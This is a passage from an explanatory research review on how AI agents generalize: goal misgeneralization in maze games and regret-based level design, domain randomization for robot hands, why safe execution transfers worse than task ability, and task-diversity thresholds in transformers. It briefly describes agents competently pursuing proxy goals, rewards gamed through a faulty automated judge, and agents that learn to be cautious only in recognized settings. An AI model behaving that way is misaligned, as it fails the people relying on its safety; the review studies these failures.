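| Cheese in the Corner | go to the top left corner | about 10% |
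| Cheese on a Dish | go to the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | collect keys | about 10% |

Below these shares, agents still did well on levels that didn't distinguish the goal from the proxy, but competently pursued the proxy on levels that did. So the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule, and Langosco and colleagues did not test smaller shares.

The thresholds also depend on the setup. In the dish game, the agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, with one grid marking the cheese and six identical ones marking the dish. The researchers repeated the dish grid to make the dish the easier cue. With only one dish grid, plain randomization was fairly robust even at small values of α.

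Longer training helped a little. When 0.1% of levels in the dish game were distinguishing, agents trained with plain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, since more training should lower ε. With even smaller shares of distinguishing levels, 1.5 billion steps of plain randomization did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

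### How an adversary finds rare levels

A designer who knew the proxy could add distinguishing levels. With regret, a program can look for them without knowing the proxy. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, a method in which one network designs levels and two agents play them. PAIRED estimates the first agent's regret as the second agent's best score minus the first agent's average score. The designer network learns to increase this gap, while the first agent learns to reduce it.

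Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two later methods that keep a store of 4,096 levels. The simpler one is robust prioritized level replay (PLR). It alternates between searching for levels and training on them:

1. The program draws a batch of new levels from the ordinary training distribution. The agent plays them without learning from them, and the program estimates its regret on each.
2. The levels with the highest regret go into the store and push out those with lower regret.
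3. At other times the agent trains on levels from the store, with high-regret levels coming up most often. The program then updates their regret estimates.

Suppose the mouse always goes to the corner. Its regret is close to zero on a level where the cheese is there. On a level where the cheese is elsewhere and 20 steps away, the best possible reward is about 0.98, because the game slightly discounts later rewards. If the mouse never finds the cheese, its regret is 0.98 and the level goes to the top of the ranking. If 1% of new levels are like this, the program will have drawn enough of them to fill the store after about 410,000 levels. As the mouse learns to look for the cheese, its regret on these levels falls and other levels replace them.

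The second method, ACCEL, also edits the training levels and estimates the regret of the edited versions. In the main experiments, an edit could move a wall or the mouse's starting point, but not the cheese. Edits therefore could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce many variations of a distinguishing level that ACCEL had already found.

Editing matters when levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal are very rare. By a rough count from the training settings, ACCEL draws about 1.6 million new levels in a run of 200 million training steps. If one in 100,000 is distinguishing, it draws only about 16, but it can produce more by editing those.

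In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods prevented goal misgeneralization when 1% of training levels were distinguishing, while plain randomization needed about 10%. ACCEL with exact regret values was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000. In the two cheese games, these methods took about 80 minutes per run instead of 40, because the agent also had to play all the candidate levels.

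### When the regret estimates are wrong

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible score on each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could calculate that score because their games are small, though Keys and Chests still required checking 21,600 possible collection orders per level. The practical alternative is to estimate regret by subtracting the agent's current average score on a level from the highest score it has ever achieved there.

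This estimate can miss the levels that matter most. If the agent has never done well on a level, its best score there is low, so the estimated regret is low too, even when the agent still has a lot to learn from that level. In the cheese games, a mouse may reach the cheese by chance, and one lucky run is enough to show that the agent could do better there. In Keys and Chests, the distinguishing levels have ten keys and only three chests, and an agent collecting keys is unlikely to open the chests quickly by accident.

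With the practical estimate, ACCEL did worse in this game than both plain randomization and PLR. It apparently did worse than PLR because it had more freedom to edit levels, which made the wrong estimates more harmful.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found the same weakness more generally. Common estimates of regret follow the agent's success rate instead, so agents spend much of their training on levels they have already mastered. They propose training on levels the agent solves only sometimes. Nobody had tested this against goal misgeneralization when Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote, and it might miss a distinguishing level that the agent never solves. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which bad luck on a level is mistaken for regret and the agent trains on that level more than it should. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues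 (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose an estimate that better identifies difficult levels, with the largest gains in big environments.

### When there is nothing to find

PLR can only replay levels that the training distribution has produced, so it cannot help when α is zero. ACCEL with restricted edits did not help in that case either. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even when α was zero and it used the practical regret estimate.

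That success depends on the designer having made the cheese's position something the program could change. The designer doesn't have to suspect that the corner is a proxy, but the search can't find a difference that the program can't produce. Shah and colleagues consider it a core difficulty to anticipate which kinds of diversity will matter. They imagine an assistant that learned to schedule a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. Every training case fits both "arrange what she prefers" and "book a restaurant", and few designers would have thought to include a pandemic to tell the two apart.

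Armstrong and colleagues let their agent explore 50 CoinRun levels with moved coins, without giving it any reward there. A proprietary algorithm produced two candidate goals that both fit the original training, roughly "get the coin" and "go to the right", and a person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures. With that single choice, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, with no human choice, reached 65.4%. The method still needs access to levels in which the two goals require different actions.

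### The reward has to be right in rare cases

Both theorems concern the true reward, and the training methods assume that the developer can supply it on distinguishing levels. This is easy in a maze, where the program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions used in practice may be wrong on distinguishing levels.

A regret-seeking adversary could make this problem worse. Suppose the reward is wrong on one level in 10,000, so that the right action earns little there and the wrong action would earn a lot. An agent that acts correctly will have high measured regret on that level, so the adversary will select the level repeatedly and train the agent toward the mistake. Under plain randomization, the error would have little influence because it is so rare.

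The issue extends beyond small games. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists adversarial environment design among current methods for building training environments for large reasoning models. Some of the systems it covers also automate the reward. In ZeroGUI, for example, a vision-language model invents tasks for a computer interface and judges from screenshots whether the agent completed them. A search for high-regret tasks would favor those where the judge wrongly fails the agent but would pass some other behavior.

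## Robot hands, quadcopters and multitask agents: what carries over to new tasks

In the maze games, the search for revealing levels could vary only the features that the designers had let the program change. Engineers who train robots in simulation face the same limit. Reinforcement learning takes millions of attempts, far too many for a physical machine, so engineers train a policy in a simulator and then transfer it to the robot. But no simulator reproduces friction, motors and camera images exactly, and a policy that relies on a quirk of the simulator fails on the real robot. A popular remedy is domain randomization, the baseline in the maze experiments, which varies the simulator's details at random so that a policy can't succeed in training by relying on any one of them.

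### Random textures and lights

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to locate an object on a table from one camera image. All the training images of the task came from a simple renderer. The program randomly varied the objects' positions and textures, the lighting and, slightly, the camera position in each image, and added up to ten distracting objects. The textures were plain colors, gradients and checks, with no attempt at realism. On 480 webcam photographs of a real table, the networks were off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. Accuracy depended at least somewhat on the number of textures, the distracting objects and the changes in camera position, but not on the random noise added to the images.

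The height of the table never varied, because one image from an uncalibrated camera gives little information about distance. A network trained at one height can rely on it, and would presumably misjudge the positions of objects on a taller table.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) formally explains why domain randomization works. Let x be the relevant property, such as the object's position, and e the irrelevant one, such as its texture. The simulator draws x and e independently and produces an image o(x, e) with label y. Training minimizes the average error over both x and e. If y does not depend on e, then e carries no information about y, and training pushes the network toward predictions that ignore e.

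This is decorrelation, and it needs both conditions. CoinRun lacked the first because its levels varied but the coin stayed next to the end wall. Robot control often lacks the second because the right action depends on what the simulator randomizes.

### A robot hand that turns a block

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a policy to turn a block to a requested orientation with a five-fingered robot hand. They trained it only in simulation. At the start of each episode, the simulator drew new values for masses (50% to 150% of the usual value), friction (70% to 130%), joint damping (30% to 300%) and block dimensions (95% to 105%). They also added noise to the observations and imitated effects the simulator lacked, including motor delays, lost tracking markers and small random pushes.

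They then trained four more policies, leaving out some or all of these additions, and counted how many rotations in a row each achieved on the real hand before it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50.

| Left out of training | Median rotations | Mean rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 18.8 |
| Observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| Varied physics | 2 | 3.5 |
| Effects the simulator lacked | 2 | 3.5 |
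| All of these | 0 | 1.1 |

Each policy had only ten trials, and the full version's results ranged from 1 to 50 rotations. The researchers alternated between policies on the same hand, though, so hardware wear is unlikely to explain the large gaps. The effect of observation noise is less clear in this table. It mattered more when cameras tracked the block less precisely. In that case, leaving it out reduced the median from 11.5 to 3.5 rotations.

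With randomization, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated practice to reach a level that it reached in 3 years without it. The real hand still did worse than the simulated one, whose median was 50 rotations. With a sphere, the real hand managed only a few rotations. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that this may be because they had not varied anything related to rolling.

### Widening the ranges automatically

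Setting all these ranges by hand takes a lot of trial and error. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the process. Their method, automatic domain randomization (ADR), starts with a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real hand, then repeats these steps during training:

1. The program picks one parameter, such as friction, and sets it to one end of its current range. It draws the other parameters at random from their ranges.
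2. It runs the policy in that environment and records the number of successes.
3. Once it has enough results for that end of the range, it compares their average with two thresholds. Above the upper threshold it widens the range by a fixed step, and below the lower one it narrows it.

The ranges therefore widen only as fast as the policy's performance allows. By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s², compared with about 9.8 on Earth.

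Akkaya and colleagues measure the breadth of training by the average logarithm of the range widths, (1/d) Σᵢ log(highᵢ − lowᵢ), where d is the number of parameters. An increase of 0.7 means the ranges are about twice as wide on average. They tested policies trained with different breadths on the block task, again with ten real trials each. The simulated test used the old, manually set ranges.

| Training ranges | Breadth | Training time | Median in simulation | Median on the real hand |
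|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | at most −0.35 | 13.8 days | 50 | 1 |
| ADR, small | −0.88 | 0.6 days | 15 | 0.5 |
| ADR, medium | −0.14 | 4.4 days | 50 | 2 |
| ADR, large | 0.13 | 13.8 days | 50 | 11.5 |
| ADR, largest | 0.39 | much longer | 50 | 42 |

The small, medium and large policies are snapshots of a single run, so the breadth of randomization and the amount of training increased together. The fairest comparison is between the policy trained with hand-set ranges and the large ADR policy, which had the same training time and settings. Both reached the maximum median in simulation, but on the real hand the median was 1 for the hand-set policy and 11.5 for the large ADR policy.

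Randomization made an even larger difference for the vision system. Without it, the system's estimates of the Rubik's Cube's orientation were off by 4° in simulation and 129° on real images, about the same as random guessing. With randomization, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

For the Rubik's Cube, ordinary software worked out the moves and the policy carried them out. Solving a full scramble took 43 successful steps. The best policy solved the cube in two of ten trials when sensors built into the cube reported the angles of its faces, and in none when it relied on cameras alone. The best policy averaged 26.8 successful steps, compared with 1.8 for a policy trained with the hand-set ranges.

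### Ignoring a difference or adapting to it

Randomizing friction doesn't necessarily teach a policy to ignore friction. Suppose the best grip force is 1 on a rough block and 3 on a slippery one, the two are equally common, and the penalty is the squared difference between the force used and the best force. If the current observation doesn't show which block is in the hand, a policy without memory has to use the same force for both. Its best choice is 2, with a penalty of 1 each time.

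A policy with memory can use earlier slips to judge whether the block is slippery. Suppose a slip is four times as likely with the slippery block as with the other one. After one slip, the probability that the block is slippery is 80%, the best force is 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6, and the expected penalty falls to 0.64. After two slips, the probability is 94%, the best force is 2.88, and the expected penalty is 0.22.

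The policy without memory is invariant to friction. The policy with memory handles both blocks better because it adjusts its actions to the friction to keep the result the same.

OpenAI's hand policies had this kind of memory: they used a recurrent network (an LSTM), which carries information from one step to the next. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes such networks as a common choice for randomized training. On the real hand, the 2018 policy with memory reached a median of 13 rotations, while two versions without memory in the policy reached 3.5 and 3. Those tests took place at different times, which may have affected the comparison. When Akkaya and colleagues reran the 2018 policy on their updated equipment, its median fell from 13 to 2.

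The simulations are better evidence. Policies with and without memory learned the task equally well and equally fast without randomization, but the policy with memory did better when randomization was added. After that policy had handled a block for five seconds, its internal state could be used to predict correctly in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

Akkaya and colleagues tested adaptation in 10,000 simulated trials with the Rubik's Cube. Over the first few flips of the cube, the hand sped up to about 4 seconds per flip, 1.6 seconds less than at the start. When the researchers erased the policy's memory after the tenth flip, the next flips took longer, although the cube and the hand had not changed. When they disabled a random finger joint mid-trial, failures jumped and then gradually declined. Performance never quite reached the level seen when the joint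 was disabled from the start, perhaps because the policy's memory still held information about the intact hand.

Varied training can thus make behavior either invariant or dependent on context. The result depends on whether the best action differs between settings and whether the agent can detect which setting it is in. The same applies to a safety rule. If training rewards caution in some settings and speed in others, an agent with memory can learn to recognize both kinds and switch between them, and adding more settings of the same two kinds won't make it cautious everywhere. A language model has the necessary memory because it can use everything earlier in its prompt.

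### When less variation in training does better

Wider variation also has drawbacks, and for some learners they can outweigh the benefits. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) compared pairs of agents on 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In the main experiments, one agent trained on the original game and the other on a noisy version, and both were tested on the noisy version. The noise changed the transition probabilities, so a move could occasionally lead to a position that the normal rules wouldn't allow. In several variants, the agent trained without noise scored higher on the test.

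This also happened with more natural changes. In two Pac-Man layouts, agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against the teleporting ones.

The main agents were lookup tables with a separate value for each combination of state and action, and they trained for only 1,000 games. Noise probably made each game less informative for such an agent, which can't apply what it learns in one state to another. Bono and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on exploration. They found that the agent trained without noise tended to lose when the two agents had tried different states and actions. But they also report a correlation of 0.43 in Pac-Man between this difference in exploration and the noise-free agent's advantage, which by their definitions means that its advantage tended to be larger when exploration differed more.

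They acknowledge that the result may not extend beyond these games and classical reinforcement learning, but it fits one finding from the robot hand. When Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges, wider ranges slowed learning, and ADR, which begins with a single environment, progressed faster than training on any of the fixed ranges. An easy start can therefore help even when the goal is a policy that copes with wide variation.

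### More environments for language-model agents

Unlike the robot hand, which did one job under many physical conditions, multitask agents have to do jobs that were absent from training. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), handles new tasks partly by adapting to each one over repeated attempts. On 30 held-out tasks written by hand, its score rose from one attempt to the next, as did the scores of human players.

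Several recent experiments with language models vary the number of training environments. *RLVE* (2025) uses environments that generate problems and check the answers automatically. Four models trained on increasingly large collections with the same setup, and every enlargement improved their results on 50 held-out environments. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the gain is unlikely to come from having more problems to train on.

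*Agent-World* (2026) covers a wider range, with tool-using agents trained on 0 to 1,978 environments. Their average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The largest gain it highlights was in web search, from 7% to 47%. Performance improved markedly from 10 to 100 environments and from 100 to 500, then more slowly.

*EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns for models trained on 50, 75 and 85 environments, but its evidence is weaker because the first step adds 25 environments and the second only 10. The second gain would be smaller even if every environment helped equally.

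New environments usually bring new kinds of tools and tasks, so these experiments increase coverage and the number of tasks together. They also measure only whether the agent completes the task, and an agent can complete a new task while ignoring a safety rule it followed in training.

### Why safe execution may be harder to learn

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safety often carries over to new tasks less well than ability. They argue that better training methods may not fix this, because how to do a task safely can depend on the task in a more complicated way than how to do it at all.

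A drone may have to reach a target on the other side of a wall. If safety doesn't matter, a small change in the target calls for a small change in direction, but if the drone has to avoid the wall, the same change may switch the best route from the left side to the right. A learner that has seen both targets can copy both routes, but it then has less information about the route to a third target than it would if safety didn't matter.

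The *Lipschitz constant* measures this sensitivity. For a rule K that assigns a way of acting to each task, it is the largest possible value of

(difference between K(Q₁) and K(Q₂)) / (difference between Q₁ and Q₂)

over all pairs of tasks Q₁ and Q₂. If the constant is L and a new task lies at a distance r from a training task, copying the answer from the training task gives an error of at most Lr. To guarantee an error below ε in this way, every new task needs a training task within ε/L. If tasks can vary in k independent ways, the number of training tasks required grows roughly as (L/ε)ᵏ. Doubling L then multiplies it by 8 when k = 3 and by about 1,000 when k = 10. A learner that finds the underlying pattern may need far fewer, so a high constant suggests difficulty but doesn't prove it.

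### What the theorem proves

The proof concerns *linear-quadratic control*, a standard problem in engineering. The state of the system changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + Dwₜ,

where x is the state, u the agent's action and w a disturbance. At each step the agent pays xᵀQx + uᵀRu, a cost for being away from the zero state plus a cost for acting. The matrix Q defines the task, and everything else is the same for all tasks. The unsafe controller minimizes the average cost under random disturbances. The safe controller minimizes the cost under the worst disturbances of a limited total size, which engineers call H∞ robustness. In both cases, the action is a matrix K(Q) multiplied by the state.

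Under certain conditions, Slutzky and colleagues prove that

Lip(K_safe) ≥ [α³ / (‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖))] · Lip(K_unsafe).

Here ‖A‖ measures how strongly the current state carries over to the next step, ‖B‖ measures the effect of actions, and ‖R⁻¹‖ is large when some actions incur little penalty. α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely these extremes coincide in one direction of the system.

One set of simulations used ‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1 and α = 0.9, which makes the factor in brackets 0.243/‖A‖. With ‖A‖ = 0.05, the safe rule must be at least 4.9 times as sensitive as the unsafe one. With ‖A‖ = 0.35, the factor falls to 0.69, so the theorem no longer shows that the safe rule is more sensitive. In the simulations, the safe rule was consistently more sensitive, even in systems that violated the theorem's conditions.

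The factor can be arbitrarily large, but only because ‖A‖ can be very small. When it is, the unsafe controller hardly depends on the task, while the proof's lower bound for the safe controller does not shrink to zero. The safe controller therefore need not be extremely sensitive, even when the factor is huge.

### Copying safe and unsafe teachers

The experiments test whether this difference affects learning. In each setting, one student learns to copy a safe teacher and another learns to copy one that ignores safety. The researchers compare the students' copying errors because comparing rewards would be misleading when a safety requirement changes how much reward is achievable.

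For the quadcopter, a simulated 27-gram drone, each task is a target position. One safe teacher avoids 25 forbidden cubes, and another is trained to withstand worst-case pushes of up to 20% of the drone's weight. The students learned from 30 targets and were tested on 10 new ones.

The customer-records experiment uses a web application in which an agent creates and updates business records. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the teacher, with or without seven safety rules in its prompt. One rule requires a warning before saving personal data, and others require warnings about suspicious entries, such as a phone number that doesn't have 10 digits. The students were copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. They never received the rules and could learn them only from demonstrations of 24 tasks. The test used 6 other tasks.

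| Setting | Teacher | Error on seen tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, 64,000 training tasks | safe | 0.01% | 12.7% |
| | unsafe | 0.13% | 0.14% |
| Linear system, 800 training tasks | safe | 0.02% | 40.2% |
| | unsafe | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Quadcopter | safe, avoids cubes | 0.006% | 1.4% |
| | safe, withstands pushes | 0.007% | 1.9% |
| | unsafe | 0.003% | 0.25% |
| Customer records | safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
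| | unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |

For the linear system and the quadcopter, the error is the squared difference from the teacher's output, divided by the squared size of that output. For customer records, it is the share of actions that don't exactly match the teacher's. None of these figures measures how often crashes or unsafe acts occur.

On new tasks, the quadcopter students trained on the two safe teachers had errors about six and eight times as large as the student trained on the unsafe one. In the larger linear experiment, the student fitted the safe controllers more closely than the unsafe ones in training, but its error on new tasks was about 90 times as large with the safe controllers.

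One of the two linear experiments used 80 times as many training tasks as the other, and its safe student's error was about a third as large. This suggests that adding tasks reduces the error, but slowly in this problem, where tasks can vary in 55 independent ways. The comparison is rough because the student with more tasks learned the controller matrix itself, while the other learned individual actions.

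### Does this apply to language models?

The theorem covers one notion of safety in linear systems, not language models, and it uses the Lipschitz constant as a stand-in for the difficulty of generalizing. The evidence for language models is the customer-records experiment, which found a gap in the direction the theory predicts, but a much smaller one.

The scoring method may also contribute to that gap. The safe teacher has to send warnings, so its demonstrations contain 324 more steps than the unsafe teacher's, about 12% of its total. A differently worded warning counts as an error, even if it would serve the user just as well. On new tasks the safe student's error rate was 9 percentage points higher than the unsafe student's, so mistakes on the warning steps alone could account for most of the difference. The two students did about equally well on seen tasks, so wording can't be the whole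 explanation if it is equally hard to match on every task. But it may be harder to match on new tasks, because those warnings may have to mention unfamiliar fields.

Slutzky and colleagues conclude that training on more of the same kind of safety examples may not be enough, and suggest looking for representations of tasks that make safe behavior easier to predict. Their language-model experiment doesn't test whether more examples would be enough, because it doesn't vary the number of training tasks. It also leaves out reinforcement learning and student models that can read the rules. The student model it uses is far smaller than the models behind commercial agents.

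The argument probably applies less to refusals than to safe execution. Once a model recognizes a request as harmful, it can decline in much the same way for every task, so the main difficulty is recognizing the harm. An agent that carries out a legitimate task safely has to work out different precautions each time. In the customer-records tests, the agent had to know which entry was suspicious and send the warning immediately before filling it in.

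## Transformers trained on regression problems: how many tasks it takes to learn a general method

An agent that has to work out new precautions for every task needs a general method, because stored answers to old tasks won't be enough. Linear regression is convenient for studying when a model learns such a method, since researchers can calculate what an ideal memorizer and an ideal generalist would each predict. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) compared transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with both ideals in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*.

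Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. A prompt contains up to 16 examples, each pairing an input x, also eight numbers, with an answer y = w·x + noise, where the noise has a variance of 0.25. The transformer predicts each answer from the examples before it. Its weights don't change while it reads the prompt, so it has to infer the task from the examples, which researchers call *in-context learning*.

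Before training, the researchers drew M task vectors from a normal distribution. Every training prompt used one of these M tasks, with new inputs and noise. Training always used 128 million prompts in total, so each task got fewer prompts when M was larger (two million with 64 tasks, about 3,900 with 32,768). The test used new task vectors from the same distribution.

### Two ideal predictors

The lowest possible training error belongs to a predictor that knows the M training tasks and assumes that one of them produced the prompt. Let Eᵢ be the total squared error that training task wᵢ makes on the examples so far, and σ² the noise variance. The predictor's estimate of the task is

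ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ/2σ²).

This is an average of the training tasks, in which tasks that fit the examples well count for far more than the rest. The best predictor for new tasks is ridge regression, which ignores the list of training tasks and computes

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X contains the inputs in the prompt, y their answers and I the identity matrix. Ridge regression finds the task that best fits the examples, with a slight pull toward zero that fades as examples accumulate.

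Suppose each task is a single number, the training tasks are −1 and 2, and the prompt comes from a new task, w = 1. If every example happens to be x = 1, y = 1, the two estimates are:

| Examples in the prompt | Memorizing predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.99 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 2.00 | 0.98 |

More examples bring ridge regression closer to the right answer, but they only make the memorizing predictor surer of the wrong one.

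### Where extra data changes its effect

With up to about 64 training tasks, Raventós and colleagues' transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor, doing as well as possible on the training tasks but poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it gradually moved toward ridge regression, and with tens of thousands it nearly matched ridge regression on new tasks. Its errors on the training tasks were then larger than the memorizing predictor's, so training had not fully minimized its objective.

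The researchers next doubled and quadrupled the number of prompts by increasing the batch size, without adding tasks. The extra prompts made the transformer less like ridge regression when there were between 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁴ tasks (about 1,000 to 16,000), and more like it when there were 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more. The *task diversity threshold*, the number of tasks at which the effect of extra data reverses, therefore lies between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵. The threshold was in the same place when the researchers doubled the number of training steps instead of the batch size.

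Below the threshold, repetition helps the model tell the individual training tasks apart, which lowers its training error. Above it, the model seems to train much as it would with an unlimited supply of tasks, so extra prompts mainly make its version of ridge regression more accurate. Results from a smaller transformer support this reading. Above its threshold, its learning curves closely resembled those of a copy trained on a new task in every prompt. Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in training favors the general method, but they did not identify it. They ruled out the possibility that the transformer memorizes the tasks but stores them imprecisely. When they blurred the memorizing predictor's list of tasks by the amount that helped it most on new tasks, the transformer still did better.

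The threshold depends on the model and how it is trained:

- Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse.
- The smaller transformer, with half the layers and half the width, had a threshold of about 2¹¹·⁵, or 2,900 tasks. Making it deeper or wider raised the threshold, though widening the original model had no effect.
- The threshold roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled, from about 2¹⁴ in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁶ in 32. That is modest growth, since the number of tasks needed to fill the space evenly rises exponentially with dimension.

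### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer an explanation for the threshold. They treat training as a contest between the memorizing and the generalizing predictor, in which each gains from a low error on the training data and loses from being complicated. If N is the amount of training and M the number of tasks, the logarithm of the odds in favor of memorizing is

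η(N, M) = γN¹⁻ᵅ · [L_gen(M) − L_mem(M)] − ln 2 · [K_mem(M)ᵝ − K_gen(M)ᵝ].

The first bracket is the memorizing predictor's advantage in average training loss. The weight on this advantage grows as training continues, but at a slowing rate. The exponent α determines how quickly the growth slows, and γ sets the overall scale.

The second bracket is the difference in complexity. K is the length of the shortest program that implements a predictor, which the researchers estimated by compressing the predictor's code and data. The memorizing predictor must store every training task, so K_mem grows with M. The exponent β sets how heavily training penalizes complexity. The expression has the same form as the odds calculation for refusals, where complexity determines the prior odds and the training loss is the evidence.

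The model's prediction is then a mixture of the two predictors, in which memorizing has a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶯ).

As an example with made-up numbers, if α is 0.5, the loss advantage times γ is 0.02, and the complexity term is 10, then η = 0.02√N − 10. After 10,000 steps η is −8, and the model almost purely generalizes. After 250,000 steps η is 0, and the predictors have equal weight. After a million steps η is 10, and the model almost purely memorizes. Researchers call this pattern *transient generalization*. The model learns the general method early because it is simple, then loses it as evidence builds up for the more accurate but more complicated predictor. This loss of generalization can't be seen in the training loss, which keeps improving.

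Setting η to zero gives the time at which the two predictors are level:

N* = [complexity term / (γ × loss advantage)]^(1/(1−α)).

Adding tasks delays this point by making the memorizing predictor more complex and reducing its loss advantage. The advantage shrinks because a long list of random tasks resembles the distribution they came from. If more tasks doubled the complexity term in the example and halved the loss advantage, N* would rise sixteenfold, from 250,000 steps to four million. With enough tasks, the model could keep using the general method for any practical length of training.

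Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, on a classification problem and on predicting draws from an urn of colored balls. They trained transformers in 72 setups, with 11 runs in each, and fitted only α, β and γ in every setup. In regression, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions. Wider networks had a lower β, meaning a weaker penalty on complexity, so they memorized more. This is consistent with Raventós and colleagues' finding that larger models had higher thresholds.

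The fit covers predictions on the training tasks but not on new ones. The complexity estimates are also rough. In three of the classification setups, the researchers had to multiply the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five to get good results.

### Whether the general method lasts

Raventós and colleagues say that above the threshold, more training only brings the model closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues say this is a mistake caused by measuring only the distance to ridge regression. With 256 or 512 tasks, their transformer moved closer to both ridge regression and the memorizing predictor over 100,000 steps, but apparently faster toward the memorizing predictor. They think the model would probably end up memorizing at every number of tasks they examined, though perhaps only after very long training.

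That forecast goes beyond the data. Some of their models leveled off before memorizing fully, which the formula doesn't predict, and lowering the learning rate over time only sometimes removed the plateau. Raventós and colleagues trained the smaller transformer on eight times its original data, and the threshold didn't change. The setups also differ, since Wurgaft and colleagues used an eighth of the noise variance. Neither group has shown what unlimited training would do, but in both sets of experiments, a model trained on a moderate number of tasks could generalize for a while and then get worse.

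### Many tasks from one part of the sphere

These new test tasks all came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, asked what happens when training leaves out part of the task space. Each of their tasks is a vector of length 1 in ten dimensions, and so a point on a sphere. They trained only on tasks within an angle φ of a fixed pole. This *cap* covers half the sphere at 90° and all of it at 180°. Each prompt had a new task, so every model saw about 7.4 million tasks.

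When trained on tasks from a cap smaller than about 120°, the transformer handled new tasks inside the cap but did worse outside it. With larger caps, it did about equally well everywhere, even on tasks almost opposite the pole. Millions of distinct tasks did not produce a general method when they were too similar. Adding noise to the answers moved the threshold to about 135°.

The threshold stayed near 120° for networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers, and for tasks with as few as three dimensions. A 120° cap covers 75% of the sphere in three dimensions but 94% in ten, so the share of the task space that training covers can't determine the threshold. The angle between the training tasks and the most distant test tasks seems to matter more.

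When the prompt contained few examples, specialists beat ordinary least squares (ridge regression without the pull toward zero) on tasks inside their own cap, because training had already narrowed down the likely tasks. A developer who tested only inside the cap might well prefer the specialist. Some models also generalized partially. Those trained on caps of 45° or more already did better on distant tasks than an ideal predictor that assumes every task lies inside the cap.

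Goddard and colleagues then varied the number of tasks, from 4 to 2,048, together with the angle. The 480 models fell into three groups:

| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | New tasks far outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few for the size of the cap | poor | poor |
| Many, from a small cap | good | poor |
| Many, from a large cap | good | good |

Too few tasks and too narrow a range of tasks are thus separate problems, and either can prevent broad generalization. Similar transitions appeared at about 135° in a classification problem. In a nonlinear regression problem, they appeared at about 60° or 135°, depending on how the researchers sampled the tasks.

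Training on tasks from a wide cap doesn't prepare a transformer for every kind of change. Goddard and colleagues point to other experiments in which transformers failed on tasks at right angles to all the training tasks, and largely failed when the relationship between inputs and answers changed its form, even after varied training.

### Does the number of tasks matter in itself?

Two papers from November 2026 test these interpretations with models simple enough to analyze mathematically. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied models that cannot learn new features, meaning new internal representations of the input. Such a model computes a fixed set of quantities from the prompt, and training only sets the weight of each.

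Like a transformer, these models first predict from the average training task, then approximate ridge regression, and finally start to memorize. Turnbull and Simon explain this order by writing the memorizing predictor as a sum of polynomials. The most useful early term multiplies each example's input by its answer, adds up the results and applies the total to the new input. This term is a product of three quantities, so it has degree three, and with long prompts it comes close to ridge regression. Higher-degree terms pull the estimate toward the nearest training task. Since the models learn simple terms first, the general method is roughly a partly learned version of the memorizing one.

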